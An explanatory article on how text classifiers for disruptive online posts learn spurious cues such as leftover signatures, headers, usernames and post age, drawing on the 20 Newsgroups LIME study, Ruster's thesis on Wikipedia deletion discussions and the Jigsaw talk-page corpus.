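# Text classifiers for disruptive online behaviour that learn formatting and author identity instead of language

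## How a classifier can learn the wrong thing from text

Websites that host discussions receive far more posts than their staff or volunteers can read, so many use software to find posts that harm a discussion, for example by attacking another participant. The software is a text classifier, a program that assigns a piece of text to a class such as "disruptive" or "constructive". Research teams use different names for the first class (toxic, abusive, hateful) and define it differently, but their classifiers work in much the same way.

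A classifier for disruptive behaviour almost always learns from labelled examples, rather than hand-written rules, what separates one class from the other. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) examined 63 public collections of labelled posts in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* and noted that nearly all systems for detecting online abuse depend on such a collection. If the two classes also differ in something besides their language, such as markup or the name of a frequent participant, the classifier can sort posts by that difference and still score well. In a 2016 study of Wikipedia deletion discussions, for instance, pieces of signatures such as "utc" were among the strongest features.

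### From posts to weights

Building a classifier starts with posts, often several thousand, that people have read and labelled. A program splits each post into tokens, which are mostly words but can be any string of characters, such as a number, a username or a bit of web code that the cleaning step missed. It then counts how often each token occurs in each post and ignores the order, hence the name "bag of words". The resulting table has a row for each post and a column for each token, and most of its entries are zero. In an example from scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, part of the documentation for a popular Python machine-learning library, 2,034 posts contain 34,118 different tokens, and the average post has 159 of them.

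Raw counts give common words like "the" too much influence. A standard correction, tf-idf (term frequency times inverse document frequency), multiplies each count by a factor that grows as the token gets rarer. The simplest form of this factor is ln(N/n), where N is the number of posts and n is the number of posts that contain the token. With 1,000 posts, a token that occurs in all of them gets ln 1 = 0, and a token that occurs in ten gets ln 100, about 4.6. A username that occurs in ten posts therefore gets the same factor as an insult that occurs in ten posts.

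The simplest models are linear. They give every token one weight and add up:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is the tf-idf value of the first token in the post, w₁ is the weight of that token, and b is a constant. If the score is above zero, the classifier flags the post as disruptive. Training searches for the weights that make the scores best match the human labels. Afterwards, anyone can sort the tokens by weight and judge whether those at the top of the list look sensible, which is called feature inspection. Neural networks such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, spread the same information over millions of parameters, so researchers need indirect methods to find out which tokens matter.

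Nothing in the training procedure defines disruptive language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem across machine learning, attributes much of it to training that rewards correct labels without specifying how the model should reach them. If an irrelevant feature is easier to learn than the relevant ones, or less noisy, the model tends to rely on it. People insult each other in thousands of ways, and they also quote insults and use them as jokes among friends, whereas a timestamp has the same format every time.

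To check whether the weights work on new posts, researchers keep part of the labelled data out of training and use it as a test set. They usually split the posts at random. This is a fair test for many purposes, but it does little to expose a misleading token that occurs in both parts.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a forum has 500 constructive and 500 disruptive posts. One editor wrote 100 of the constructive posts, and 90 of these contain the token "utc" because the editor usually signs with the date, the time and "UTC" (Coordinated Universal Time). The token also occurs in 10 of the other 400 constructive posts and in 10 of the disruptive posts.

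"utc" occurs in 100 of 500 constructive posts (0.20) and in 10 of 500 disruptive posts (0.02). The logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.20/0.02), is 2.30, which makes the word strong evidence that a post is constructive. Naive Bayes, a linear method, calculates its weights directly from such ratios. Without the editor's posts, the shares are 10 of 400 (0.025) and 10 of 500 (0.02), and ln(0.025/0.02) is only 0.22, so nearly all of the apparent evidence came from one person's signature.

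A crude classifier that flags every post without "utc" catches 490 of the disruptive posts but also flags 400 of the constructive ones.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the "utc" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all posts with the right label | 590/1,000 = 0.59 |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are disruptive | 490/890 = 0.55 |
| Recall | Share of disruptive posts that the classifier flags | 490/500 = 0.98 |
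| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2PR/(P + R) | 0.71 |
| Macro F1 | Average of the F1 of each class, with equal weight | (0.71 + 0.33)/2 = 0.52 |
| False positive rate | Share of constructive posts that the classifier wrongly flags | 400/500 = 0.80 |
| AUC | Chance that a random disruptive post scores higher than a random constructive one, with ties counting half | 0.59 |

AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the cut-off for flagging a post, and a value of 0.5 means guessing. The rule ignores what people wrote and still reaches an F1 of 0.71, but flagging every post would already give 0.67. Macro F1 is stricter because it also counts how badly the rule does on the constructive class.

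Without the editor's 100 posts, the rule gets 500 of the remaining 900 right, the same number as flagging every post would, and its AUC falls to 0.50. The rule was nine points more accurate than a coin toss on the full set, but it can't distinguish disruptive posts from others when someone else wrote them. In a real classifier, "utc" would be one of thousands of weighted features, so the problem would be harder to spot.

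A random test split does not reveal any of this. If 80% of the posts go into training and 20% into the test, about 80 of the editor's posts end up in training and about 20 in the test, and about 18 of those 20 contain "utc". The classifier learns the cue from the 80 training posts, and using it on the other 20 raises its test score. A new random split gives much the same result, so averaging over many splits does not help either. An author-disjoint split, which keeps all of an author's posts on the same side, would help.

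### Spurious cues, author cues and group terms

In the example, "utc" is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that goes with the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the language is disruptive. Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that does not come from cause and effect. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, started from a sample of 65 papers and found very few that relied on the causal definition. Researchers tended to object to a correlation for one of four other reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it does social harm. The definition above uses the first reason. All four often apply to the same cue, as they do to "utc", but not always. For example, a habitual troublemaker's username may go on predicting trouble on the same site for months,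 even though it is irrelevant to the language of the next post.

An association in the data also does not prove that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this by having a language model edit a suspicious pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning, then measuring how much the classifier's prediction changed. One task was to decide whether a second sentence contradicts a first. The combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10, about as lopsided as "utc" in the invented forum, yet neither of the two models tested depended on it. A table of frequencies is therefore only grounds for suspicion. A large weight in a linear model is better evidence, because the model uses the weight directly to compute the score. Retraining without the token or testing on other data is better still.

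Two kinds of spurious cue recur in online discussion posts. Formatting residue is markup, timestamps, encoding fragments and platform-added markers that remain after the text is cleaned. An author cue is anything in a post that reveals who wrote it, such as a username, a signature or a stylistic habit. A token can be both. The editor's "utc" is residue from a signature, and it also identifies the editor because hardly anyone else on the forum leaves it in.

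Author cues are harder to remove, because writing style remains after a signature is deleted. In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) trained BERT to detect hate speech, then tried to identify who wrote a post from the model's internal representation of it, the list of numbers from which the model derives its verdict. With 25 Reddit users, a simple linear classifier picked the right one 40% of the time, compared with 8% for always picking the most frequent author. The figure was 41% before any hate speech training, so the training did not make these users easier to identify. On a set of tweets by ten authors, the figure did rise with training, from 84% to 88%, compared with 53% for always picking the most frequent author. Most of the author information was therefore present before the hate speech training, and its presence does not establish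 that the verdicts depend on it.

Researchers use "identity" to mean both who wrote a post and the social groups a post mentions. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used the second sense when they studied "identity terms" such as "gay" or "muslim", which are less ambiguously called "group terms". In their comments from Wikipedia talk pages, "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, and early classifiers gave the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The sentence discloses something about its writer, but it doesn't help identify them because so many people could have written it.

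The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An author-disjoint split exposes a classifier that recognises particular people. It does little to expose one that relies on the word "gay", because many authors on both sides of the split use it. Removing timestamps usually does no harm, but deleting a group term may remove the part of the sentence that makes it an attack. Dixon and colleagues kept the group terms and added 4,620 presumably harmless training passages from Wikipedia articles to balance the harmful and harmless examples containing those terms. On artificial test sentences built around group terms, the average AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960. On ordinary comments, the AUC barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of random passages brought no gain, so the extra data alone did not cause the improvement.

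Group terms remain a problem for newer models. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, a BERT classifier reached 92.6% accuracy on CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity and the groups they mention. Its accuracy was 59.0% on the worst combination of group and label.

### The newsgroup classifier

The best-known early demonstration of a text classifier relying on author cues and leftover formatting uses messages from 20 Newsgroups rather than disruptive posts. This collection of about 18,000 messages from 20 internet discussion groups of the early 1990s has long been used to compare text classifiers. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell messages in the atheism group from messages in the Christianity group. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly, a high score for two groups that share so much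 vocabulary.

The paper introduced an explanation method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain one classification, LIME makes many copies of the message with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The words with the largest weights in this model form the explanation. Because the copies are a random sample, the explanation carries some uncertainty. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty in detail.

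For the newsgroup classifier, LIME highlighted words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the email-style message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of prolific posters. A guest on the podcast Data Skeptic gave an example from the same data: the name Keith appears in 12% of the atheism messages, and nobody called Keith posted in the Christianity group.

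A blog post about the method, *LIME*, describes a test of this kind of explanation on a different classifier, a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees). The classifier gave one message an estimated 0.57 probability of "atheism". Deleting "Host" and "NNTP", another header word, from the message lowered the estimate to about 0.31 and changed the predicted class.

Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how the cues had affected accuracy. They collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, and used them to compare the original classifier with one trained after many of the misleading words were removed by hand.

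| Accuracy | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup test messages | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| New web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by their newsgroup scores would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. There, the original classifier was only seven points better than chance, and the cleaned one scored almost twelve points higher. The cleaned classifier still did far worse on the web pages than on the newsgroup messages. Some of that gap may come from cues that nobody removed, and some surely comes from web pages and newsgroup messages being different kinds of text. The original classifier's drop from 94.0% to 57.3% should therefore not be attributed entirely to headers and names.

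In a further experiment, crowd workers with no training in machine learning could find the bad words. They looked at LIME's explanations and marked the words that seemed irrelevant to the topic. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and showed the result to new workers, for three rounds in all. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under eleven minutes of work by successive people. These classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

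The scikit-learn developers had run into the same cues two years before the LIME paper. The 2014 edition of scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* describes an option that strips headers, signatures and quoted replies from the messages. *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, the note that accompanied the code change, explains that signatures matter because they identify the person posting, and the person identifies the group. In the current documentation, a naive Bayes classifier for four of the groups has a macro F1 of 0.88 on the full messages and 0.77 after stripping. The test messages are all later than the training messages, but splitting by date was not enough to remove the advantage because the same people were still posting.

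People's names also appear in messages written by others. In scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, "keith" and "caltech" are among the five most influential tokens for atheism. In the example message it shows, someone else is replying to Keith, and their software has copied Keith's university email address into the reply. After stripping, both tokens drop out of the top five and "religion" enters it.

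Removing headers, signatures and quotes became the recommended practice for this dataset, and the copy on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, comes without them. But the removal rules are rough. The code in Debian's *twenty_newsgroups.py* looks for the last blank line or row of hyphens in a message and removes everything below it as a signature, so a message of several paragraphs with no signature loses its final paragraph. The scikit-learn developers describe their rules as neither perfect nor standard and leave the option off by default, so anyone who doesn't turn it on gets Keith's email address along with the text of the messages.

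## Wikipedia deletion discussions: leftover markup and signatures

Anyone who thinks an article does not belong in the English Wikipedia can propose deleting it. Editors then debate the proposal, usually for a week, on a page called an Articles for Deletion discussion. They recommend keeping the article, deleting it, or another outcome such as merging it into a different article. An administrator weighs the arguments and decides. The discussions often become heated because some editors would keep almost anything that interests a few readers, while others want stricter standards.

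In *Did I Say Something Wrong?*, a master's thesis from Koblenz in Germany, Ruster (2016) trained classifiers to tell disruptive posts in Wikipedia deletion discussions from constructive ones. In the 1960s the psychologist Thomas Gordon began advising people in conflict to use "I"-messages, which describe the speaker's own feelings, and to avoid "You"-messages, which tend to convey blame. This advice led Ruster to ask whether constructive posts contain more "I" and disruptive posts more "you". He also wanted to know which other words set the two classes apart, so he was more interested in the classifiers' weights than in their accuracy. Some of the heaviest weights were for leftover formatting.

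### Labels from the block log

Ruster started from a June 2015 copy of Wikipedia with 326,538 deletion discussions. The copy stores every revision of a page as a complete text without marking who wrote which part, so an editor who undoes vandalism appears to have written the whole restored page. Ruster therefore used WikiWho, an algorithm that traces each word to the editor who introduced it. WikiWho's precision was 95% in its developers' own evaluation, so it still attributes some words to the wrong person. He left out contributions from people without an account, because several people can share an IP address. The final collection had 3,467,402 posts.

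Nobody had labelled these posts, and there were far too many to label by hand, so Ruster used the block log, which records each time an administrator stopped someone from editing. Each entry includes the time and usually a reason in the administrator's own words, but not the post that led to the block. Ruster assumed that this post came shortly before the block, so he labelled a post disruptive if an administrator blocked its author within one day of it, and constructive otherwise.

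The log contained 821,074 blocks of registered accounts. Only 16,548 had stated reasons like "personal attacks", "harassment" or "vandalism". He considered this too few, so he counted all blocks except those with clearly unrelated reasons, such as malfunctioning bots, copyright violations and editors who had asked for an enforced break. This left 800,737 blocks, many of which had nothing to do with tone.

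He chose the one-day window by comparing his classifiers' average performance across nine windows, from 13 hours to six days. Accuracy was 62.58% for 13 hours, 62.96% for one day and 58.77% for six days. The decline after one day makes sense if posts written long before a block seldom caused it. But labels that classifiers predict well are not necessarily correct, because choosing the window by accuracy can favour a window because of any regularity in the data, including a spurious cue.

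Disruptive posts made up less than 1% of the collection, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have been over 99% accurate. Ruster therefore balanced the classes, using all the disruptive posts (21,213 by his count) and the same number of randomly chosen constructive posts. On this balanced set, random guessing would be 50% accurate.

### Three classifiers

The two classifiers were a support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes. An SVM is a linear model like those described earlier, with weights chosen to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes while allowing some posts to fall on the wrong side. Both classifiers used tf-idf values and word stems, so "deleted" and "deleting" both became "delet".

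The third classifier took the order of words into account. It used a language model that estimates the probability of each word from the three words before it, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole post:

P(post) = ∏ P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₃, wᵢ₋₂, wᵢ₋₁)

Many sequences of four words never occur in the training data, so the model also uses shorter sequences and sequences with gaps. Ruster trained one such model on disruptive posts and another on constructive posts, then assigned each new post to the class whose model predicted it better.

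He tested all three with tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. He also repeated every test with only 162 function words, such as "you", "but" and "for", to see whether these carry enough information by themselves.

### Cleaning the posts

Wikipedia's editors write in wikitext, a simple markup language that also allows some HTML, the language of web pages. Ruster wanted to keep only the words people had chosen themselves, so he removed HTML tags and the styling rules inside them but kept the text between the tags. He also removed wikitext codes for bold, italics and lists.

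Ruster deleted the addresses of external links but kept any display text the editor had supplied. Deleting only the punctuation from "[http://ddg.gg]" would have left "http", "ddg" and "gg", as if the editor had written three words. He kept links to Wikipedia's own policy pages because editors often cite a policy to tell someone off. A link to the rule against personal attacks, "WP:NPA", became the single token "WPNPA".

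Templates are ready-made passages that editors can insert into a page. If the page contains only a short code such as "{{Like}}", a program can find and delete it. But an editor can also have the software copy the template's text into the page, where nothing marks it as ready-made. Ruster counted identical posts and wrote regular expressions (text search patterns) to remove the most common copied templates, but rarer ones remained.

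He discarded all posts from accounts whose names end in "Bot". These included SineBot, a program that adds signatures for editors who forget them.

Ruster then removed the signatures themselves because editors can customise them, which adds words unrelated to the discussion. Signatures also identify authors, and he wanted the classifiers to rely on what a post said without learning whose posts tend to precede a block.

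Finally, he removed punctuation and digits and lowercased all letters. This turned "b4" (before) into "b", and a date left over from a signature would keep only its letters.

### Why signatures and tags survived

An editor signs a post by typing four tildes, as Wikipedia's guideline *Signatures* recommends, and the software replaces them with the signature when it saves the page. The default signature contains links to the editor's user page and talk page, followed by the time, the date and "(UTC)", according to *Implement new signature requirements*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track their work. A regular expression can match this format easily, but editors can replace it with almost any combination of wikitext, HTML and styling, including slogans and coloured lettering. Ruster's patterns covered the standard signatures and many customised ones, and he accepted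 that they would miss others.

The omissions were unlikely to be spread evenly. Ruster suspected that the most active editors are most likely to customise their signatures, because they know how to do it and want other people to recognise them. They also write most of the text: about 11.5% of the registered participants had written 90% of the posts. Ruster gave the invented example of an active editor whose signature contains "I am Steve". If the signature survives cleaning and Steve's posts are mostly constructive, "I" may look typical of constructive posts, and Ruster was trying to find out whether it is.

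HTML tags could survive cleaning if WikiWho had already damaged them through an attribution error. Ruster ran WikiWho before he cleaned the posts, because cleaning every revision first would have taken too much computing time. His example is the post `<i>this</i> is great`, where the tags italicise "this". If WikiWho credits the first angle bracket to another editor, the post becomes `i>this</i> is great`. The cleaning program no longer recognises the opening tag, and it removes a closing tag only together with its opening tag, so both remain. When it later deletes the symbols, the result is "i this i is great".

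In lowercase text, the two stray letters look the same as the pronoun "I". This may be related to an odd result in Ruster's study. "I" made up 1.07% of the words in constructive posts and only 0.64% in disruptive posts, yet the classifiers weighted it towards disruptive. "Me", "my" and "myself" were all more common in disruptive posts. Ruster suggested that a few constructive posts might contain "I" very often. Leftover tags and signatures could produce a similar pattern. He checked the cleaned posts by eye and found them mostly satisfactory, but did not count how many tags and signatures remained.

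### The most influential words

On random samples, the SVM classified 67.73% of the posts correctly, naive Bayes 61.60% and the language model 58.45%. Ruster thought reliable conclusions would require scores of about 80%, but he still inspected the ten most extreme terms in the SVM, five for each class.

Seven of the ten were specific to Wikipedia. They included "fancruft" (an insult for material that interests only devoted fans), "nom" (from the stock phrase "delete as per nom", meaning for the reasons given in the nomination) and a link to the page where editors appeal against deletions. "You" and "your" were among the top five for disruptive posts, as Gordon's advice would suggest. "You" was also more than twice as frequent in disruptive posts across the full collection, so this finding does not depend on the SVM alone.

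The strongest term for disruptive posts was "keep", although it occurred almost as often in constructive posts (19.90%) as in disruptive ones (22.75%). "Fuck" ranked only 17th, although it was about 15 times as common in disruptive posts (0.77% compared with 0.05%). Training an SVM sets its weights to classify as many posts correctly as possible, and a word that appears in about one in five posts can affect more classifications than a rare insult, even if its frequency differs only slightly between the classes. A high rank therefore doesn't prove that a word is typical of disruptive language.

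Ruster offered two explanations for why the word "keep" predicted a block. People defending an article they helped to write may lose their temper, and he did find personal attacks in posts containing the word. Some of them also create extra accounts, known as sock puppets, to make it look as if several people want to keep the article. Administrators block these accounts for deception when they discover them, however polite the posts were.

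"Small" was also among the ten, with one of the SVM's largest weights. In these discussions it is often an HTML element that shrinks the text, not the English adjective. Ruster could not say why so many of these elements had survived, but malformed tags and misattributed brackets are plausible causes, since he found that many posts contained faulty HTML.

### The oldest discussions

Ruster repeated his tests with new random samples and got similar results each time. But when he replaced the random constructive posts with the oldest ones, all three classifiers improved, and the SVM came close to the 80% he wanted.

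| Classifier | Accuracy, random sample | AUC, random sample | Accuracy, oldest posts | AUC, oldest posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, all words | 67.73% | 0.750 | 79.12% | 0.890 |
| SVM, function words only | 58.34% | 0.620 | 60.27% | 0.660 |
| Naive Bayes, all words | 61.60% | 0.390 | 69.77% | 0.470 |
| Language model, all words | 58.45% | 0.518 | 66.56% | 0.541 |

Naive Bayes on all words has AUC values below 0.5, which is odd because its accuracy is well above 50%. The SVM's accuracy and AUC are more consistent, and they rose together.

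Feature inspection cast doubt on this apparent success. The SVM's ten most extreme terms now included "oct" and "utc". When Ruster read the posts, he found that these tokens mostly came from incompletely removed signatures rather than from people discussing October or Coordinated Universal Time. He concluded that the classifier might have learned to recognise one or more editors, and that this could partly explain the better scores.

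The explanation is reasonable, and it resembles what happened with the newsgroup classifier and its prolific posters. Ruster did not test it, though deleting "oct" and "utc" and retraining the SVM would have shown how much of the gain depended on them. He also contradicts himself about which class the tokens indicated. When he presents the results, he suggests that the signatures belonged to very active, constructive editors, but in his later discussion of errors he lists "oct" and "utc" among the top five terms for disruptive posts.

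The tests with function words partly substitute for the missing experiment, because the list of 162 words excludes signature fragments. Switching to the oldest posts improved the SVM by only 1.9 percentage points when it used these words alone, compared with 11.4 points when it used the full text. Most of the improvement therefore depended on words outside the list. These include "oct" and "utc", but also thousands of ordinary words, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the signatures.

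### Recognising people or recognising a period

Another possible explanation, which Ruster does not discuss, is that the classifier separated the classes by the age of the posts. He writes that he used all available disruptive posts, as before, and then took the same number of constructive posts in chronological order, starting with the oldest. Read literally, this means the constructive posts came from Wikipedia's early years and the disruptive posts from the whole period up to 2015. Any feature that distinguishes older posts from newer ones would then have helped the classifier, regardless of who wrote them.

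This is an inference from his description of the sampling. A figure caption in the thesis instead describes the sample as the chronologically first 19,237 posts, but that cannot be the whole sample. The classes must have been the same size, because the SVM's accuracy of 79.12% is exactly halfway between the 68.26% of disruptive posts and the 89.98% of constructive posts it identified correctly. Disruptive posts usually make up less than 1% of all posts, so the first 19,237 would have contained fewer than 200 of them.

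The number makes more sense as the size of each class. Ruster reports 179 constructive posts for every disruptive one in his original data. With 3,467,402 posts in total, that works out at about 19,260 disruptive posts, very close to 19,237. (The 21,213 that he gives for the random samples fits a different dataset in the thesis, in which he merged posts by the same author.)

The block log also makes a post's age a useful cue. *User:Hut 8.5/indef blocks 2*, a Wikipedia editor's analysis of a March 2008 copy of the database, counts blocks by month from December 2004. There were 840 in that first, incomplete month, 1,902 in January 2005, 13,524 in October 2005 and 25,574 in March 2007. If Ruster's copy of the log also starts in December 2004, hardly any earlier post could be labelled disruptive, even if it was full of insults and an administrator blocked its author the same evening, because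 the log would have no record of that block.

One of two influential terms that fit this explanation well is "vanity", which editors used for self-promoting articles. Ruster writes that the word disappeared after 2004, when Wikipedia adopted the broader term "conflict of interest", and he gives this as one probable reason for the better scores. His date seems too early, because *Criteria for speedy deletion expanded* (2005), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, still referred to "vanity pages" in July of that year. A gradual decline would also have made "vanity" a sign of an early post, though a less exact one.

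The other term is "oct". If an editor's signature regularly survived cleaning, it would leave "utc" all year but "oct" only in October, and the other months' names would appear too. A single month among the top ten terms suggests that an unusually large share of one class's dated posts came from that month. The stemming program that Ruster used shortens "October" to "octob", so "oct" must come from dates with an abbreviated month. Individual editors might have preferred this format, or it might have been common in the early years. If it was common, patterns written for the later format would have missed many people's signatures at once.

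The age of the posts might also explain a term that puzzled Ruster. "Per" was the strongest sign of a disruptive post, although it mostly occurs in "delete as per nom", which is not an attack. If that phrase was still rare in the earliest discussions, "per" would indicate a newer post, and all the newer posts in this sample were disruptive. Nobody has checked when the phrase became common.

When Ruster took his constructive posts from later periods, the scores did not rise, as they should have if any difference in age were enough. This seems to count against the explanation. But the early years may have been unusually easy to recognise because of their vocabulary and date format, and Ruster did not have time to try every period. A few editors may also have dominated the early discussions, in which case a classifier could recognise both the editors and the period.

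The age of the posts explains more of the odd terms than the identity of their editors does, but the thesis does not include tests that could distinguish the two explanations. Drawing both classes from the same months would prevent the classifier from using a post's age to predict its class. Testing only on authors absent from the training data would show how much the classifier's performance depended on having trained on posts by the same people.

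### Overlapping merged posts

Ruster ran into a separate problem when he tried to give the classifiers more context. A single post may look harmless even if its author has been getting angrier all day, so he merged posts that the same editor had written within one day. He used a sliding window whose start moved forward one post at a time. If an editor wrote posts A, B and C in one day, the program produced the texts ABC, BC and C, so post C appears in all three.

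This is harmless as long as the three texts are all in the training set or all in the test set. In a random split, ABC may end up in the training set and BC in the test set. The classifier has then seen every word of BC, almost always with the same label, and can get the answer right by recognising an unusual name or a spelling mistake. With random splits, the SVM reached an accuracy of 86.78% and an AUC of 0.950, the best result in the thesis. Ruster recognised the cause and reported the score as an error.

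For his main results on merged posts, he divided the data into ten consecutive blocks, which keeps most overlapping texts together. Accuracy fell to 43.18% for the SVM and from 81.50% to 55.26% for naive Bayes. The SVM did worse than chance, which suggests that something else had gone wrong.

The likely reason is the order of the data. Ruster reports that five of the ten runs had four disruptive posts for every five constructive ones, and that the other five had the reverse. The training data would have these proportions if the file listed all posts of one class before all posts of the other. Each class would then fill five of the ten blocks, and setting one block aside for testing would leave four blocks of its class and five of the other. Every test block would contain only the class that was less common in training. A classifier that had learned nothing and always chose the more common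 class would be wrong every time.

The software that Ruster used for the SVM and naive Bayes returned no AUC for these runs, which supports this reading. AUC compares disruptive posts with constructive ones, so it is undefined when the test contains only one class. The imbalance probably pushed the SVM's score well below what it would have been in a fair test, although Ruster expected it to have little effect. The drop from 86.78% to 43.18% therefore overstates the effect of the overlap. The language model's scores are a better guide to how useful the merged posts were, because Ruster divided each class into blocks separately, which kept its tests balanced. It scored 53.24% on merged posts and 58.45% on single posts.

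The tests on single posts had a milder form of the same problem. No post appeared twice, but the SVM and naive Bayes used random splits, so posts by the same editor could appear in both the training and test sets. Ruster found 10,067 blocks that followed a post in a deletion discussion within 13 hours. The one-day window contained roughly 20,000 disruptive posts, or up to two per block on average. The classifiers may often have been trained on one of a blocked editor's posts and tested on another from the same day, perhaps from the same argument.

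### Blocks as labels

Ruster's labels would have been unreliable even if the text had been clean. An editor may be rude in one discussion and helpful in another on the same day, but a block marks all of those posts as disruptive. Some blocks had nothing to do with any post. An administrator noted that one was for a legal threat sent by email. Another 7,363 participants had been blocked before they first wrote in a deletion discussion, evidently for something they did elsewhere on Wikipedia.

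Sock puppets caused further errors. Administrators blamed them for 109,042 of the blocks, or 13.62%. Some of these accounts attacked other editors, while others wrote calm and apparently objective arguments to look like independent supporters. Ignoring these blocks would not have fixed the problem, since the rude posts would then have counted as constructive. Ruster recommended that future studies leave out anyone ever caught using a sock puppet.

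The opposite error is also likely. Under Wikipedia's guidelines, administrators should assume good intentions, and they use blocks only as a last resort. Many unpleasant posts therefore have no consequences for the people who wrote them, and these posts count as constructive in Ruster's data.

To gauge the difficulty of the task, Ruster showed thirty random posts to four people and asked whether each post would lead to a block within a day. They were right 55% of the time on average. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.18. Ruster did not regard this as a proper study, and 120 answers are too few to distinguish 55% from guessing. Still, people who read the posts in isolation found little in the wording that pointed to a block.

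This makes the SVM's 67.73% look less reassuring. The program learned from tens of thousands of examples, so it may have picked up real patterns that four untrained readers missed. It could also use cues that the readers would have ignored, such as a formatting tag or a phrase typical of sock puppets. A classifier is more likely to rely on such cues when the language reveals little about the label. Later collections of Wikipedia comments use labels from human readers, which avoids the guesswork about blocks but does not remove signatures from the text.

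### Separating signatures from comments today

Wikipedia's software still doesn't mark where a signature begins, which was the basic difficulty at the time of Ruster's thesis. When an editor types four tildes, the software stores the finished signature as ordinary page text. In a long-standing feature request, *User signatures should be wrapped in a span*, paxed asks for an invisible HTML tag around each signature so that programs can tell it from the rest of the post. A related proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would store the username and time in a special code, but other developers raised concerns about the extra computing time and signatures that contain further codes.

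Wikimedia has made new signatures more regular, however. Since July 2020, its software has checked them when users save their preferences. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, a signature must not contain unclosed HTML tags or codes that keep generating new text, and it must link to the editor's user page, talk page or list of contributions. Obsolete HTML is still allowed. The check did not initially apply to existing signatures, but English Wikipedia editors later agreed to extend it to them, provided the affected users got a month's notice.

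Wikimedia introduced these rules for DiscussionTools, an extension that adds a reply button to each comment and so has to detect where comments end and who wrote them. According to MediaWiki's developer documentation, *Extension:DiscussionTools/How it works*, the program first converts the page from wikitext to HTML, usually with the Parsoid parser. It then searches the text outside quotations for a timestamp in the site's date format and checks whether a link to a user's pages comes before it. If so, it records a comment with its author and time, and marks everything from the first such link to the end of the timestamp as the signature.

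A research team could use this output to delete signatures without writing a pattern for each style. Coloured lettering and unusual fonts matter much less because the program looks for the link and the date. Working from HTML also avoids the lost angle bracket, as long as the program reads the complete page before anyone divides it into posts. Parsoid also records which parts of a page come from templates, but it cannot do this for template text that an editor has copied into the page, so Ruster's search for identical posts would still be useful.

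The author's name is as valuable as the clean text because it lets a team keep each author's posts out of either the training set or the test set, and check whether a suspicious token comes from one editor or many. The timestamp lets the team compare posts from the same month, a comparison missing from Ruster's test on the oldest discussions.

The method is less reliable at finding where a comment begins. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Document design constraints for re-styling talk pages in read mode*, a developer of the program explains that it can reliably detect a comment's author and time, but has to assume that each comment starts where the previous signature ended. An unsigned comment therefore becomes part of the next signed one. This is worse for a classifier than a leftover timestamp, because one person's insult may be attributed to another person and given the label of that person's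 comment.

The 2020 rules apply only to what editors have saved since then, so older posts keep their original signatures. The program accepts only dates that exactly match MediaWiki's formats, and MediaWiki's help page for the reply button warns that it will not detect some customised signatures. Anyone repeating Ruster's study would still have to search the cleaned posts for month names and "utc", especially in the early years. They would also have to look for words before the user link, which the program treats as part of the comment. For example, if Steve signed as "I am Steve" and only his name was a link, "I am" would stay in the text.

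## The Jigsaw Wikipedia comments: signatures and IP addresses in the training text

Ruster had to guess from the block log which posts were disruptive. A year later, researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, paid people to judge comments. The comments came from talk pages, where editors discuss an article or leave each other messages. Many later classifiers learned from this corpus and its successors. Their text still contains pieces of signatures and the IP addresses of people who were not logged in.

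### The talk-page corpus

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, started from a January 2016 copy of the English Wikipedia. They compared successive versions of each talk page and treated the text added by each edit as one comment, which produced 95.1 million comments. Editors usually remove personal attacks quickly, so the current pages would have lacked many attacks that the page history keeps. Many of the comments were automatic or ready-made notices, so they filtered out bots and the most common notices, which left 63.4 million.

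From these they selected 115,737 comments for labelling. Of a random sample of 37,611, 0.9% were attacks. The other 78,126 came from people whom administrators had blocked for personal attacks, and were the five comments each person made around the time of a block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. Blocks influenced which comments entered the corpus, but crowd workers decided the labels. At least ten workers read each comment and answered whether it contained a personal attack or harassment, and the majority answer became the label. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 (on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa).

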